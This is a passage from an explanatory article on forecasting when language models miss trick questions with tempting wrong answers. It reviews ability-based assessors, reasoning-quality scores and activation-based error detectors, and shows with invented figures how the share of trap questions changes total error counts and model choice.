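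The ADeLe figures look much better than PredictaBoard's, but they come from an easier test. ADeLe's 20 benchmarks range from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so an assessor can do well by recognising which questions come from a hard benchmark. Even an assessor based on averaged word embeddings scored 0.81 on familiar tasks. PredictaBoard's MMLU-Pro questions are more alike, which makes it harder to tell which ones a model will miss. Trap questions may be harder still, because a trap and its matched control can differ by a single word.

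### Whether the scales measure lures

None of the 18 scales measures how tempting the intuitive wrong answer is. By definition, a trap question needs little knowledge or calculation, so the bat-and-ball problem would probably get low ratings on most of the scales. An assessor given only low ratings will predict that the model answers correctly.

The scale for identifying relevant information comes closest to measuring how tempting a wrong answer is. Its higher levels cover questions that include distracting details or depend on something unstated. It might therefore give a high rating to an economics problem with a red herring, or to the car wash question, which depends on the car being at the car wash. But the scale rates how hard the relevant information is to find, so it may not capture the difficulty of the bat-and-ball problem, which has no irrelevant details and leaves nothing out.

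The instructions for Unguessability cover only the number of answers to choose from, although its definition also mentions the chance of error for someone who follows obvious cues. "Walk or drive?" would count as a two-option question with a 50% chance of a correct guess, even though most of Wunderlich's models never chose the right answer.

The scale for unfamiliarity could mislead an assessor. Its lowest level is for questions so common that their solutions are widely memorised, such as the riddle about what gets wetter the more it dries. Familiarity normally helps a model, but it made errors more likely on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, which also look familiar.

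Using a language model as the rater creates another problem. GPT-4o itself missed most of BrainBench's trick questions. A rater that misses a trap can't rate it as demanding, so its forecast will be wrong on the questions where a warning would be most useful.

Zhou and colleagues invite other researchers to add scales, and lure strength would be a natural one. Researchers could measure it by asking people for the first answer that comes to mind and counting how many give the lure. Li and colleagues found that models did better on everyday choices when the lure was weaker, which suggests that such a rating would help. To test this, researchers could train one assessor with the new scale and one without, then compare their predictions on traps and matched controls that neither had seen.

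### Evidence from the model itself

Another approach is to look for signs of trouble in what the model writes or computes. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish between models with the same accuracy that reason differently. They had nine open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answer each question 16 times. For each attempt, they averaged the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens, on the assumption that these show where a model is unsure. They kept the 10% of attempts with the highest averages, and GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning in a sample of them for consistency, logical flow, usefulness and factual grounding.

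DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both 63.6% accurate on MATH-500, but their Filtered Reasoning Scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively. The model with the highest average accuracy across all six benchmarks ranked only seventh on average Filtered Reasoning Score. Models with higher scores on one benchmark also tended to do better on others, in both accuracy and reasoning.

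The grades are only moderately reliable. They were within one point of people's grades 78% of the time, but two grades chosen at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. Better reasoning also does not always mean more correct answers. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident attempts were correct slightly more often than the DeepSeek model's (79.3% against 77.1%), but its reasoning scored 69.7 against 88.5. Someone who only cares whether an answer is right might prefer Phi-4-Reasoning.

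The score describes a model as a whole, so it can't predict the model's answer to a particular question. The six benchmarks cover mathematics, science and common sense, and none is made up specifically of questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. A model whose confident reasoning is poor may well be more likely to get such questions wrong, but these results don't show whether it is. Reasoning can also be coherent and confident but wrong, as when it recommends walking to a car wash to get a car washed. GPT-4o-mini had the correct answers when it graded the reasoning, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

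*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) uses a model's activations, as does Hong and colleagues' work on recall and reasoning. The researchers gave a model a question together with a possible answer and trained a detector to predict from the activations whether the answer was correct.

The detector combines three signals. The first is the change in activations from one layer to the next. Much of the information about wording stays the same between layers, so subtracting one layer's activations from the next layer's removes it and leaves a signal that works better on new subjects. But this also removes useful information about the model's state before the change. The second signal restores a little of that information by recording which of a limited number of regions the activations fall into at the end of the answer. The third is the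 direction of the activations at six layers, without their size.

The researchers trained the detector on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on others, using three open models. When it chose between the possible answers, it was up to 12% more accurate than a detector with only the first signal and up to 21% more accurate than a simple classifier that read a single layer, though the typical gains were smaller.

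The detector scores answers supplied to it rather than predicting what the model will say. For the bat-and-ball problem, it would have to score "5 cents" above "10 cents", even if the model itself would have answered "10 cents". That would be a good test of whether the activations contain a sign that the intuitive answer is wrong which the model doesn't use, but the detector was tested on ordinary benchmarks of science, common sense and factual knowledge. The method also requires access to activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

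A real forecast would have to use activations from before the answer begins. Hong and colleagues measured their direction on the last token of the question. A researcher could check whether a model misses an altered riddle when its activations at that token point towards recall. PredictaBoard accepts assessors that use activations, although its first ones used only the text.

### Why the trap rate matters

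A user who can't predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly can still estimate its total errors from its scores and the share of questions that are traps. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 98% of ordinary questions and 60% of traps correctly, and someone asks it 1,000 questions. If 1% are traps, the model makes about 20 errors on the 990 ordinary questions and 4 on the 10 traps, or 24 in all. If 20% are traps, the same model makes 16 errors on the 800 ordinary questions and 80 on the 200 traps, or 96 in all, which is four times as many.

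Which model is better can also depend on the trap rate. The table adds two invented models, one that makes half as many errors on ordinary questions and one that makes half as many on traps.

| Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on traps | Errors per 1,000 with 1% traps | Errors per 1,000 with 20% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 24 | 96 |
| 99% | 60% | 14 | 88 |
| 98% | 80% | 22 | 56 |

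The second model is the best choice when 1% of the questions are traps, and the third is best when 20% are. The two make the same number of errors when about 5% of the questions are traps. A buyer who knows all the scores but not the trap rate therefore can't tell which of the two to choose.

An assessor's value also depends on how common traps are. Suppose it flags 80% of traps and 5% of ordinary questions, and a person reviews the first model's answers to the flagged questions. If 1% of 1,000 questions are traps, the person reviews about 58 answers and finds 4 errors. If 20% are traps, the person reviews 200 answers and finds about 65 errors. These error counts assume that the reviewer recognises every error, which is optimistic because many people get the car wash question wrong themselves.

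Having a language model review the answers may not work either. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Newer models may be better reviewers, but a reviewer that makes the same intuitive error as the first model will approve the wrong answer.

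Rare traps can also go unnoticed when researchers grade a forecaster. Researchers often check calibration, meaning whether answers with a forecast of 98%, for example, turn out to be right 98% of the time. ADeLe's forecasts were well calibrated, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks and 1 point on familiar tasks. But suppose an assessor forecasts 98% for every question in the example with 1% traps. Its forecast is 38 points too high for each trap, but the model's overall accuracy is 97.6%, so the calibration error is only 0.4 points. To reveal the problem, researchers would have to report calibration on traps separately.

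Samani and Atkeson point out that tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, and recommend using inputs similar to those a system will receive in use. A company can do this by drawing a random sample of its own questions. If it finds 3 traps among 300, its best estimate of the trap rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. In the example, that would mean between 21 and 31 errors per 1,000 questions. Reviewers may overlook traps that fool them, so it is safer to check the model's answers as well, against a calculation or a known outcome where possible. Counting the wrong answers then gives the error rate without an estimate of how many questions were traps.
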